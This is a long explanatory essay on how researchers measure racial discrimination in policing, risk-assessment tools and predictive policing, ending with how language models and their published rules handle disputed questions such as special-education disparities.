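*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers can sometimes measure discrimination at a later stage even if an earlier stage was biased. Its example is a prosecutor deciding whether to charge people the police have arrested. If the prosecutor sees only the case file, a researcher with the same file can compare cases that differ only in race. This comparison shows whether the prosecutor treats people differently by race, even if the police arrested some of them unfairly.

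The argument depends on *subset ignorability*, the condition that among people who reach the later stage with the same recorded facts, nothing else that affects the decision differs by race. This is plausible for a prosecutor working from a file. Gaebler and colleagues concede that the condition is harder to defend for police use of force, because the same officer decides to stop someone and to use force in quick succession. The officer also sees and suspects things that never appear on a form. In a reply, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo criticize prominent studies for relying on subset ignorability when biased stops may have skewed the data.

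The two teams are partly answering different questions, and a single comparison of recorded rates can overstate one answer and understate the other. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the officers who stop Black people for trivial reasons are also unusually aggressive. They use force in 30 of those 100 stops, and would use it just as often against anyone they stopped. The recorded rates of force are then 25% for Black people and 20% for white people. This looks like a 5-point bias in the decision to use force after a stop, but there is no such bias. The combined effect of race is 15 points, because 30 of the 200 Black people had force used against them in stops that would not have happened if they had been white.

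A newer challenge concerns whom officers meet. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, studied New York stops of men and boys aged 17 to 26 between 2003 and 2013. Among stops in the same area, season and shift, and under other similar conditions, officers used force about 2.3 percentage points more often against Black and Hispanic people than against white people. When Leavitt and colleagues allowed for as much bias in stops as Knox and colleagues had, the gap grew, which supports the earlier finding.

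But some officers may be quicker to use force and also more likely to patrol the blocks where more Black and Hispanic people live. Under the same recorded conditions, one encounter might have a 50% chance of involving a Black or Hispanic person and another a 58% chance. Differences of this size could be enough to make the gap in force statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to census figures, 77% of the encounters took place in areas mixed enough for differences this large. The officer's exact beat is also missing from about 80% of the records, so many of the comparisons cover a larger area.

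Leavitt and colleagues do not show that officers' patrols differ in this way, and they warn against treating the result as evidence that there is no discrimination. The remedy depends on the cause of the disparity. A department should change how officers use force if they treat people differently in the same situation, but it may need to change where it sends officers if the aggressive ones work mainly among minority residents.

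Better records would help more than another correction formula. Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to photograph a random sample of passing cars, then matching the license plates to police files. Researchers would then know which drivers the police could have stopped but did not, how fast they were driving, and what condition their cars were in.

### Risk-adjusted regression in three steps

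*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) examines the narrower decision of whether to frisk someone an officer has already stopped. In 2.2 million New York stops from 2008 to 2011, officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people.

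When Jung and colleagues controlled for nearly everything that officers had recorded before the frisk, the ratio fell to about 1.2. One control was whether the officer had noted "furtive movements", which is related to race but poorly predicts whether someone has a weapon. Controlling for such notes produces included-variable bias, because it treats frisks as justified even when the risk of a weapon did not justify them.

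*Risk-adjusted regression* uses these details only as far as they predict a weapon. The first step is to estimate each person's risk. Jung and colleagues trained a model on the people officers frisked in 2008 and 2009, using all the recorded facts, including race, to predict whether the officer would find a weapon. They then used the model to estimate risk for everyone officers stopped in 2010 and 2011.

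The second step compares people with the same estimated risk. The regression is

log-odds of a frisk = θ_group + g(risk),

where g describes how the chance of a frisk changes with risk, and θ_group is the remaining difference between a group and white people. Black and Hispanic people had about twice the odds of a frisk as white people who were equally likely to have a weapon. This gap is larger than the raw one because the white people whom officers stopped were more dangerous on average. The model estimated that 2.7% of them had weapons, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people.

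The third step checks whether something the officer saw but did not record could explain the gap. Jung and colleagues assumed a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that could be more common in one group than another. Even with this assumption, officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than equally risky white people. To test whether tripling the odds was a large enough allowance, they built artificial data with a known answer and deleted 20 facts about the circumstances of each stop. The range they calculated still included the right answer.

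This is strong evidence of an unwarranted disparity, but it does not show that officers intended to discriminate. In the same artificial data, the chance of a frisk did not depend directly on race, yet the risk-adjusted odds were still 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people. The simulated officers relied on facts that were more strongly associated with race than with weapons.

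The method also takes the stops as given, so it does not measure any unfairness in the decision to stop someone. If officers stopped many Black people on weak grounds, as the lower weapon rate suggests, the analysis counts those people only as low-risk people whom an officer might frisk.

### When the purpose of a stop is disputed

Jung and colleagues chose frisks because a frisk has a clear purpose, protecting the officer, and a recorded outcome that matches that purpose. The purpose of a stop is less clear. An officer may be looking for a robbery suspect, searching for drugs or trying to deter crime, and no single measure of risk covers all of these.

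The result of an outcome test can depend on what the searches are meant to find. Suppose officers find weapons on 2% of the Black people and 2% of the white people they search. They also find marijuana, but no weapon, on another 10% of the white people and 5% of the Black people. If only weapons count, the hit rates are equal. If marijuana counts too, the rates are 12% for white people and 7% for Black people, which suggests that officers are searching Black people on weaker evidence. Better statistics cannot settle which result to use, because that depends on whether finding marijuana justifies a search.

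Deterrence is harder to measure, because a frisk that finds nothing might still discourage someone from carrying a gun the next day. Defenders of high stop rates argue that deterrence protects people in high-crime neighborhoods, who have the most to gain from effective policing. Jung and colleagues consider a version of this argument in which frisking low-risk people prevents more crime in these areas than elsewhere, and a larger police presence makes each frisk easier to carry out. They therefore added the precinct and type of location to their regression. The odds ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people but stayed at about 2.0 for Black people.

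Different policies for different precincts therefore cannot explain why officers frisked Black people more often than equally risky white people in the same kind of place, though they could explain why officers made more stops in some neighborhoods. Controlling for location can also hide bias if a department treats a neighborhood as dangerous partly because its residents are Black.

Critics reply that police can stop a neighborhood's residents too often and still protect them too little. Residents need officers to answer calls and solve serious crimes, and a large number of stops doesn't show that officers are doing either. In Chouldechova's national figures, police cleared fewer than half of violent crimes. In New York, officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research showing that officers could have found the same number of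 weapons with far fewer frisks. Heavy policing may also add to some kinds of crime. *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025), which studies police searches in Britain, notes the argument that strained relations with the police contribute to vandalism, public disorder and gang violence.

The low weapon rates are a strong argument against indiscriminate frisks, but they do not show how much crime the stops deterred. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare crime in otherwise similar places where officers made fewer stops. Stop records also omit the victims whom officers failed to help.

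Developers of a system that recommends frisks would face the same choice of purpose. If they trained it to copy officers' past decisions, it would learn to treat "furtive movements" as a reason for a frisk. If they trained it to predict weapons, it could recommend far fewer frisks, but it would not account for any deterrent effect. A department that required only equal stop rates per resident could reduce needless stops in a Black neighborhood but still leave residents there with too little protection, especially if it met the target by sending officers elsewhere.

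## Arrest records as the outcome that risk tools predict

In most US states, judges can consult a risk assessment tool, such as COMPAS, when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial or what sentence to give. The tool is meant to estimate whether the person will commit another crime. Nobody has a complete record of the crimes people commit, so developers train the tool to predict whether police will arrest the person again within a set period, often two years. Most tools also use past arrests or convictions as inputs, so errors in these records affect both the inputs and the outcome that the tool is trained to predict.

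### Offenses without arrests and arrests without offenses

Many offenses never lead to an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey in which victims had reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. Drug possession has no victim to report it, so police usually learn of it only by finding the drugs, and even then an officer may let the person go with a warning.

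Police also arrest people who have done nothing wrong. If that happens to a defendant after release, the defendant appears in the training data as having reoffended, and a high risk score for that defendant counts as a correct prediction. Crime data rarely show which arrests were wrongful.

For drug offenses, these errors are probably more common in some racial groups than in others, which makes them matter more for racial comparisons. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Part of the gap could come from how often or how publicly people use drugs, since police can more easily catch someone who buys on a street corner. Even then, arrests would be a poor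 measure of drug offending, because two people who broke the law equally often would get different labels.

### Arrests for violent crime

Some researchers prefer to test risk tools only on arrests for violent crime. Police have less discretion over these arrests, and the racial makeup of the people they arrest roughly matches the descriptions of offenders that victims give in the national survey. On this reading, Black people's higher arrest rates for violence mostly reflect higher rates of offending.

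Fogliato and colleagues checked whether violent crimes by Black and white offenders are equally likely to lead to arrest. They used about 3.5 million incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016.

| Offense | Share of offenders who were Black | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Arrest rate, white offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 52% | 67% | 73% |
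| Rape | 31% | 25% | 27% |
| Robbery | 76% | 19% | 36% |
| Aggravated assault | 46% | 44% | 62% |
| Simple assault | 39% | 43% | 57% |

Police arrested white offenders at higher rates than Black offenders for every type of crime, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Most of the gap comes from where the offenses happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, the figures were 54% and 57%. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on the figures for Michigan.

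After adjusting for the circumstances of each crime and the police agency, the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for white offenders in robberies and 3% to 4% higher in assaults. The difference was not statistically significant for murder and rape. Fogliato and colleagues warn against relying on any of these figures, because the result changed with the sample. White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black.

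One possible explanation for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders is that police put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims. Another is that residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. The data do not show which is right. They also leave out unreported crimes, and some police agencies may not submit incidents that ended without an arrest. Most Hispanic people are recorded as white. When police make no arrest, the offender's recorded race comes from a victim or witness, who may be mistaken.

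The Tennessee figures still show how an arrest label can make Black offenders look *less* dangerous than they are. A person who commits a simple assault in Nashville is about twice as likely to be arrested as one who does so in Memphis. A tool trained on the whole state would tend to underestimate the risk posed by groups that are more common in Memphis. A developer who lowered every Black defendant's score to correct for biased drug arrests would make this error worse. Some of the harm would fall on victims, and in 78% of the simple assaults by Black offenders, the victim was also Black.

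Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate the combined effect of hidden offenses on four risk tools in current use. They started with the arrest records of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas. Among people of similar age, sex and arrest history, the tools scored Black people higher than white people by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each tool's range.

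They then used national surveys of victims and drug users to estimate how often each type of offense leads to an arrest in each group. Dividing arrests by this rate gives an estimate of total offenses. For example, if police made 20 arrests and one offense in ten leads to an arrest, there were about 200 offenses. The researchers assigned a share of the offenses that did not lead to an arrest to people in the Texas data, then compared people with similar estimated offending instead of similar arrests. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points.

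This suggests that a comparison based on arrests can hide most of a tool's bias. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the method applies national arrest rates to one county and relies on guesses about who committed the hidden offenses. Arrest rates differ greatly between Memphis and Nashville, so the national rates could be far off for Harris County.

### How many hidden offenses would change the verdict on COMPAS

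Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova treat the number of hidden offenses as unknown and calculate how a tool's fairness would change as that number rises. Their main analysis assumes that police make no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants are complete. The unknown, α, is the share of white defendants who reoffended without being arrested.

If α is 12%, the reoffending rate for white defendants in the COMPAS data rises from the recorded 39% to 51%, the same as the rate for Black defendants. Assuming equal rates applies the "we're all equal" worldview to reoffending.

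The published error rates for white defendants imply roughly the following figures for every 1,000 of them. Police arrested 390 again, and COMPAS had given 187 of these a low score. Police did not arrest the other 610, and COMPAS had given 140 of these a high score. Suppose that h of the 610 were hidden reoffenders, of whom h₁ had high scores and h₀ had low scores. Then

true false positive rate = (140 − h₁) / (610 − h)

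true false negative rate = (187 + h₀) / (390 + h).

The results therefore depend on how many hidden reoffenders there are and how COMPAS scored them. The table shows the results when h is 120, which makes the groups' reoffending rates equal. The figures for Black defendants come from ProPublica's original analysis.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of high scorers who reoffend |
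|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, none of the 120 had high scores | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White, 28 of the 120 had high scores | 23% | 55% | 67% |
| White, 62 of the 120 had high scores | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| White, all 120 had high scores | 4% | 37% | 94% |

In the row with 28, COMPAS gives high scores to hidden reoffenders as often as to everyone else who was not arrested again, and in the row with 62, as often as to known reoffenders. Fogliato and colleagues think the truth probably lies between the extremes in the first and last rows.

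Equal reoffending does not remove the disparities in any of these cases. If none of the hidden reoffenders had high scores, the gap in false positive rates would shrink from 22 points to 16, but the gap in false negative rates would grow from 20 points to 32. If all of them had high scores, the false positive gap would grow and the false negative gap would shrink. Fogliato and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, at least one of the two gaps must be no smaller than recorded, however many hidden reoffenders there are. The disparities in error rates could therefore persist or grow even if reoffending were equal, which challenges those who had dismissed them as a side effect of unequal reoffending.

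By the same arithmetic, the false positive rates could match only if at least about 300 of every 1,000 white defendants were hidden reoffenders. The number would be higher if any of them had high scores. White defendants would then reoffend at a rate of at least 69%, which is hard to believe. No number of hidden white reoffenders could make the false negative rates match, because at most 140 of them could have had high scores, which would lower the white false negative rate only to 35%.

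The evidence in COMPAS's favor is much more fragile. Northpointe's defense was that a high score meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants. If just 14 of every 1,000 white defendants were hidden reoffenders with high scores, high-scoring white defendants would be slightly more likely to reoffend than high-scoring Black defendants, reversing the small recorded difference. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of calibration on the recorded data. It could fail if α were 4%, depending on the hidden reoffenders' scores, and would fail whatever their scores if α were about 7%. It would fail a stricter test, which checks each of the ten score levels, if the whole dataset contained 20 hidden reoffenders who all had a score of 8. A failure that small would have little practical importance, but because so few hidden reoffenders could cause it, passing the test is weak evidence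 of calibration.

Label bias can also make a fair tool look unfair. The researchers built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. But the tool could have been calibrated if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested. Those 1,001 would make up only 6.9% of all white reoffenders, arrested or not. In that case, a developer who lowered white offenders' scores to match the arrest data would have introduced a bias.

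These results depend on the assumption that only white defendants have hidden offenses. The paper extends the method to hidden offenses in both groups, but the direction of the change then depends on more unknowns. If police miss more reoffending by Black defendants than by white defendants, as they may for assaults in Memphis, the recorded gap in reoffending is too small. False arrests would also change the results. Suppose that police wrongly arrested 30 of every 1,000 Black defendants and that COMPAS had given all 30 a high score. They would count as correct predictions in the records, but the actual false positive rate for Black defendants would be 48% instead of 45%.

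### Patrols that produce their own evidence

*Predictive policing* software uses crime records to forecast where crime will occur, so that a department can send patrols there. Officers record the crimes they see on those patrols, and these records then affect the software's later forecasts. Courtroom tools have the same problem to a lesser degree.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug arrests across Oakland, California, with the number of drug users in each part of the city, which they estimated from a national health survey. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading maker of predictive policing software. It would have targeted Black residents at about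 twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. When the researchers fed these extra crimes back into the software, it predicted an ever larger difference in crime between the targeted areas and the rest of the city.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple mathematical model to find out when this happens. In the model, an urn holds red balls for neighborhood A and black balls for neighborhood B, and the mix represents what the police department believes about crime in the two places. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its one officer to that neighborhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball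 of the same color.

If crime is equally common in neighborhoods A and B, the mix of balls eventually settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls, so the department never learns that the crime rates are equal. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%.

This extreme result requires that the department learn about crime only where it sends officers, send more officers where it has recorded more crime, and ignore the fact that more patrols find more crime. It doesn't require biased officers, since officers in the model find crime at its true rate.

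PredPol's developers object that their software does not work this way. A company representative says in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that PredPol leaves out drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) write in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most such systems rely on crimes the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), about 80% of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% come from police at the scene.

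Ensign and colleagues added residents' reports to their model and found that they weaken the feedback without removing it. If the department gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries, and both reflect the true crime rates of 10% and 11%, their formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the long run. The correct share is 52.4%, so the reports reduce the runaway feedback to an error of about one percentage point. With their figures for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one would get about 60% of patrols instead of 57%.

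The developers' objection is therefore sound if residents report the same share of crimes everywhere. But suppose that crime is equally common in two neighborhoods, and residents report 60% of it in one and 30% in the other. A system that uses only these reports will send two-thirds of patrols to the first neighborhood. This error persists, though it does not grow over time. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues that simulated this problem in Bogotá. The software predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims reported less crime. Residents who distrust the police could therefore get too little protection, the opposite of the over-policing that Lum and Isaac feared.

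Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If the software sends patrols to an area 90% of the time, the department should randomly exclude 90% of the crimes that officers discover there from the data used to update the software. In simulations, this brought PredPol's forecasts close to the true crime ratio. The method does not correct for unequal reporting by residents, or for officers who look harder for crime in one area than in another.

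Brantingham and colleagues tested the software in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a patrol map made by either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The racial makeup of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of map. Arrests roughly doubled inside the areas that the algorithm chose, but recorded crime there also roughly doubled. This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts did. It does not show that the analysts' choices were fair, and the study did not measure stops that ended without an arrest. The study also could not test for long-term feedback, because each division switched between the two kinds of map.

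### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, the best-known of these systems, in 2020. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned tools that use only a person's profile to predict whether they will commit a crime, though the ban generally does not cover forecasts about places.

Other forms of predictive policing continue in the United States. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page describes a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units analyze Americans' financial activity and other data to choose drivers for local police to pull over. These drivers are not suspected of any specific crime. If the units learn from what the searches find, they could create the same kind of feedback as patrols do, because they learn nothing about drivers police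 don't stop.

In a newer study, Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018. They compared predictive software with *hot spots policing*, an older approach that uses simpler statistics to send officers to areas with many past crimes. Both developed feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. When the researchers trained the systems on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, the feedback in some cases sent more officers to white neighborhoods, so a city cannot assume that its records are biased in the same direction as Oakland's drug arrests.

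*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) tries to check the records themselves by comparing each area's pattern of reported crime with those of similar areas and flagging the ones that stand out. It does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records. An area might stand out because its crime really is different, and if all the similar areas underreport in the same way, none of them will stand out.

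## Language models asked about disputed disparities

Allegheny County's tool and the courts' risk scores each predict one recorded outcome. Developers instead train large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, on a vast collection of writing that includes both sides of the dispute over special education, and then on judgments of which answers are good. The models' answers can still depend on an assumption about past decisions, and that assumption is harder to notice in prose than in a score.

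### Three parts of a good answer

Suppose a user asks a language model whether schools over-identify Black children for special education. The model should answer yes if they do and no if they are instead missing Black children with disabilities, but it could support either answer with accurate figures. To support a yes, it could cite the federal risk ratio of 1.4 and the experiment in which teachers more often saw Black boys' misbehavior as an emotional problem. To support a no, it could cite the studies in which schools classified Black children less often than white children with similar test scores.

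Part of the trouble is the word "over-identify". Some people use it to mean only that the rate is higher, which is true. Others mean that schools classify Black children who have no disability, which remains in dispute. A short answer that keeps these apart could read:

In 2016, Black students were about 1.4 times as likely as other students to be in special education. Large national studies find that they are less likely to be in it than white students with similar test scores. This is evidence that schools are failing to identify Black children who need special education only if similar scores reflect similar need. Critics doubt that they do, because poor teaching also lowers scores.

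The first sentence gives the raw rate, the second gives an adjusted rate, and the last two state the open assumption. The second sentence has to specify what the studies held constant, because different adjustments give different results. Some studies that adjusted only for income still found Black students more likely to be in special education. If a model reported a single "adjusted rate" without this detail, its answer would favor one side of the dispute.

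### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

Developers now publish rules for questions like this. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the model to rely on the best-supported evidence for factual questions and generally avoid taking a stance on moral ones. When a topic has several serious views, the model should present the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to how widely accepted and well supported they are. OpenAI counts selective emphasis as a way of steering the user, and treats refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as pursuing an agenda. Under these rules, the model could not decline the question about Black children or answer it with the raw ratio alone.

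One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it is to leave out assumptions. A user asks for SAT scores by ethnicity and parents' education. The approved answer gives the averages, such as 1228 for Asian students and 1083 for white students, and adds that socioeconomic status and access to good schooling influence the differences. That is very likely true, but how much of the gap comes from schooling is the disputed point in special education. The more of the gap schooling explains, the less comparing children with equal scores reveals about unmet need.

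OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses the user would like it. A user who asks "Why do schools put so many Black children in special education who don't belong there?" should therefore get the same facts as one who asks why schools neglect Black children with disabilities. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz considers the new version much like the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance for difficult cases.

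Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a similar document called a constitution. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be accurate and comprehensive on political topics, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to present several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. For special education, preferring neutral terms would mean using "over-represented" rather than "over-identified".

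Both companies let businesses that build on their models change these defaults. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. A company that sells software to schools could likewise tell a model to encourage or discourage referrals without the teacher's knowledge.

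OpenAI has also studied whether the rules in its Spec match what people want. It asked participants to rank four possible answers to each prompt, and had a model rank the same answers by how well they followed the Spec. OpenAI concedes that the Spec leaves room for interpretation, so the result can depend on which model does the ranking. The model's rankings may also match people's partly because it was trained earlier on human preferences.

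### The federal order on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget quotes both in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), its December memo telling agencies how to apply the order. The first condition, "truth-seeking", requires models to prioritize accuracy and objectivity and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

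GovExec (2025) reports that agencies had to review existing contracts, modify those that did not comply, and update their internal rules by March 11, 2026. Companies seeking contracts must also measure and disclose political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued a letter, with the same title as the memo, to implement it within the department.

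The truth-seeking condition supports the kind of answer sketched above, since the information on special education is incomplete and contradictory. The neutrality condition is harder to apply. "Biased evaluators cause the disparity" and "Black children have greater need" are both factual hypotheses, but each has political supporters, so an official could call either one ideological. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, had described the order as aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that wanted to keep its contracts might therefore train its model to play down the first hypothesis more than the second. The memo itself is more restrained. Axios found that it resembles ordinary rules for high-risk contracts and uses "woke" only in the order's title.

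The order does not govern what school districts buy. It could still affect them if companies sell the same model to agencies and schools.

### Tests of political even-handedness

Anthropic tests even-handedness by giving a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides and having another model compare the two answers. The November 2025 scores reported by Fortune (2025) were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced all five.

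Small differences between the top scores mean little, because the scores depend on which model grades the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs in which both sides got a helpful answer but one had more depth, better evidence or a clearer structure. Claude marked these pairs as uneven, while another grading model seemed to give such differences less weight.

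*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a press article from October 2025, reports that OpenAI's own test checks for behavior such as stating personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering a contested topic from one side. The article criticizes OpenAI for never defining the bias it is trying to measure.

A paired test on special education could ask a model for one essay arguing that schools over-identify Black children and another arguing that schools under-identify them. A model that wrote two equally good essays would pass, but it could still answer a factual question about the disparity badly, for example by reporting the raw rate and leaving out the adjusted one. Passing would therefore be good evidence that the model can argue both sides, but weak evidence that it describes the research correctly.

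The tests also cover only some of the relevant conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A teacher who asks for help with one pupil's reading would probably not consider the request political. A test built from political topics would miss it, although the answer may depend on the same disputed assumption.

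### When balance misleads

The main objection to even-handedness is *false balance*, in which a weak view seems as credible as a strong one because both get the same space. The developers reply that balance is only for questions where evidence or values are divided. OpenAI warns against "false neutrality" when no valid opposing view exists.

The reply works fairly well for special education if the model applies it to each claim separately. Neither side disputes the raw rate, so the model should state it. The finding that Black children have a lower rate than white children with the same scores is also well supported, despite criticism of the samples and controls. The evidence is divided on whether this pattern means that schools are missing children who need help, so the model should present both views on that question. A model that treated all three claims as controversial would fail to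 tell the user how well supported the first two are.

The parties to these disputes also disagree about which claims are settled, so someone has to decide. George Farkas considers his findings on under-identification beyond question, but his critics disagree. Counting papers would not help much, because many of the studies that find under-identification come from one research group and control for test scores. If that control is misleading, all of those studies are affected. A model should give ten studies that share a doubtful assumption much less weight than ten independent ones.

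OpenAI wants its models to give views attention according to the evidence for them, whereas Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal "depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". Equal rigor need not produce false balance, since careful scrutiny will expose a weak argument. Anthropic's paired test is more open to the charge of false balance. If one side has less evidence, an honest pair of answers will be uneven, and the grader may mark the model down for it.

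### Helping a teacher decide on a referral

Suppose a teacher tells a language model about a third-grade boy who reads far below grade level and keeps leaving his seat, and asks whether to refer him for evaluation. The teacher has to act, so an even-handed summary of the research is not enough. The model should suggest more classroom help first if schools generally over-identify children like him, or a prompt referral if schools generally miss them.

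Neither tendency would be right everywhere. In the Florida study, Black children in mostly white schools were more likely than comparable white children to be in special education, while those in schools with few white children were less likely. Individual teachers' errors vary from school to school, but a widely used model with one tendency would push errors in the same direction across schools.

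Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should not favor anyone on the basis of protected traits unless the law or the context requires it. In OpenAI's example, students called Mike and Maria submit the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem, and both should get 5 out of 5. This is clearly right for a proof, because the page contains everything the grader needs. But if a teacher describes the same behavior more harshly when the child is a Black boy, a model that treats equal descriptions equally will carry the teacher's bias into its advice. A model that instead discounted every complaint about a Black boy would fail those who need help, and the school could face a claim of intentional discrimination.

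A better approach is for the model to improve the description by asking the same questions about every child, including what he did and how often, how his classmates read, what reading instruction he has had, and what help the teacher has already tried. The answers would help the school distinguish a disability from poor teaching, as the law already requires. The model should also avoid making a diagnosis, and it could follow the approach in OpenAI's rules on medical questions. Under those rules, when a user reports dizziness on standing up, the model should explain possible causes and recommend a doctor if the symptoms persist, but should not tell the user that they have a particular condition.

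When the teacher cannot answer the questions and the model must still lean one way, it could favor the option that would do less harm if it were wrong. That usually means suggesting a prompt referral for a reading problem and being more cautious when the likely result is an emotional disturbance label. The model does not need to know the boy's race to reason this way.

### Recognizing when groups differ

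*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognize when they should distinguish between groups, since treating everyone alike is not always fair or accurate. Its 16,000 questions cover eight scenarios. Some questions are *descriptive* and depend on facts, such as whether the compulsory draft in the United States applies to women as well as men. Others are *normative* and depend on values. For example, calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. The paper separates both types from *correlation* tests, which concern associations between groups and traits. Its results from ten models indicate that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing methods for reducing bias may weaken it.

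*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers another explanation for the poor results. Models may be able to recognize the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler than working out what those differences imply. The researchers therefore had the models first identify any relevant group difference and then make the decision. On four benchmarks and ten models, this did significantly better than asking for the decision in one step. It also beat a one-step method strengthened by a simulated leak of the test questions.

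Splitting the task would help with the question about over-identification, since a model that first identifies the difference in raw rates is less likely to deny it for the sake of equal treatment. It would help less with the referral, because the model would first have to establish whether Black and white children with the same test scores differ in need, which researchers have not settled. These benchmarks can score a model's answer only where their designers have an answer to compare it with.

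### Drafting a pupil's program

If the school classifies the boy, the teacher may ask the model to draft his individualized education program. The draft can still affect how much he learns and where, even though the model no longer has to judge whether he has a disability. It might set a goal of a full year's progress in reading or only half a year's, and propose help in his ordinary classroom or in a separate one. Shifrer found that labeled students face lower expectations, which is a reason to check such goals carefully.

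A district could check for unequal treatment by giving the model the same notes many times and changing only the child's name or stated race. If the drafts set lower goals for one group on average, the model is treating children with the same notes differently. The experiments on teachers used the same design.

The check would miss bias in the notes themselves. If a teacher writes "aggressive" about a Black boy and "restless" about a white boy who behaves the same way, the model could treat each set of notes consistently and still recommend a separate classroom only for the Black boy. The check would also miss goals that are too low for every child. To find those, the district would have to compare the drafts with what similar children achieved with good teaching.

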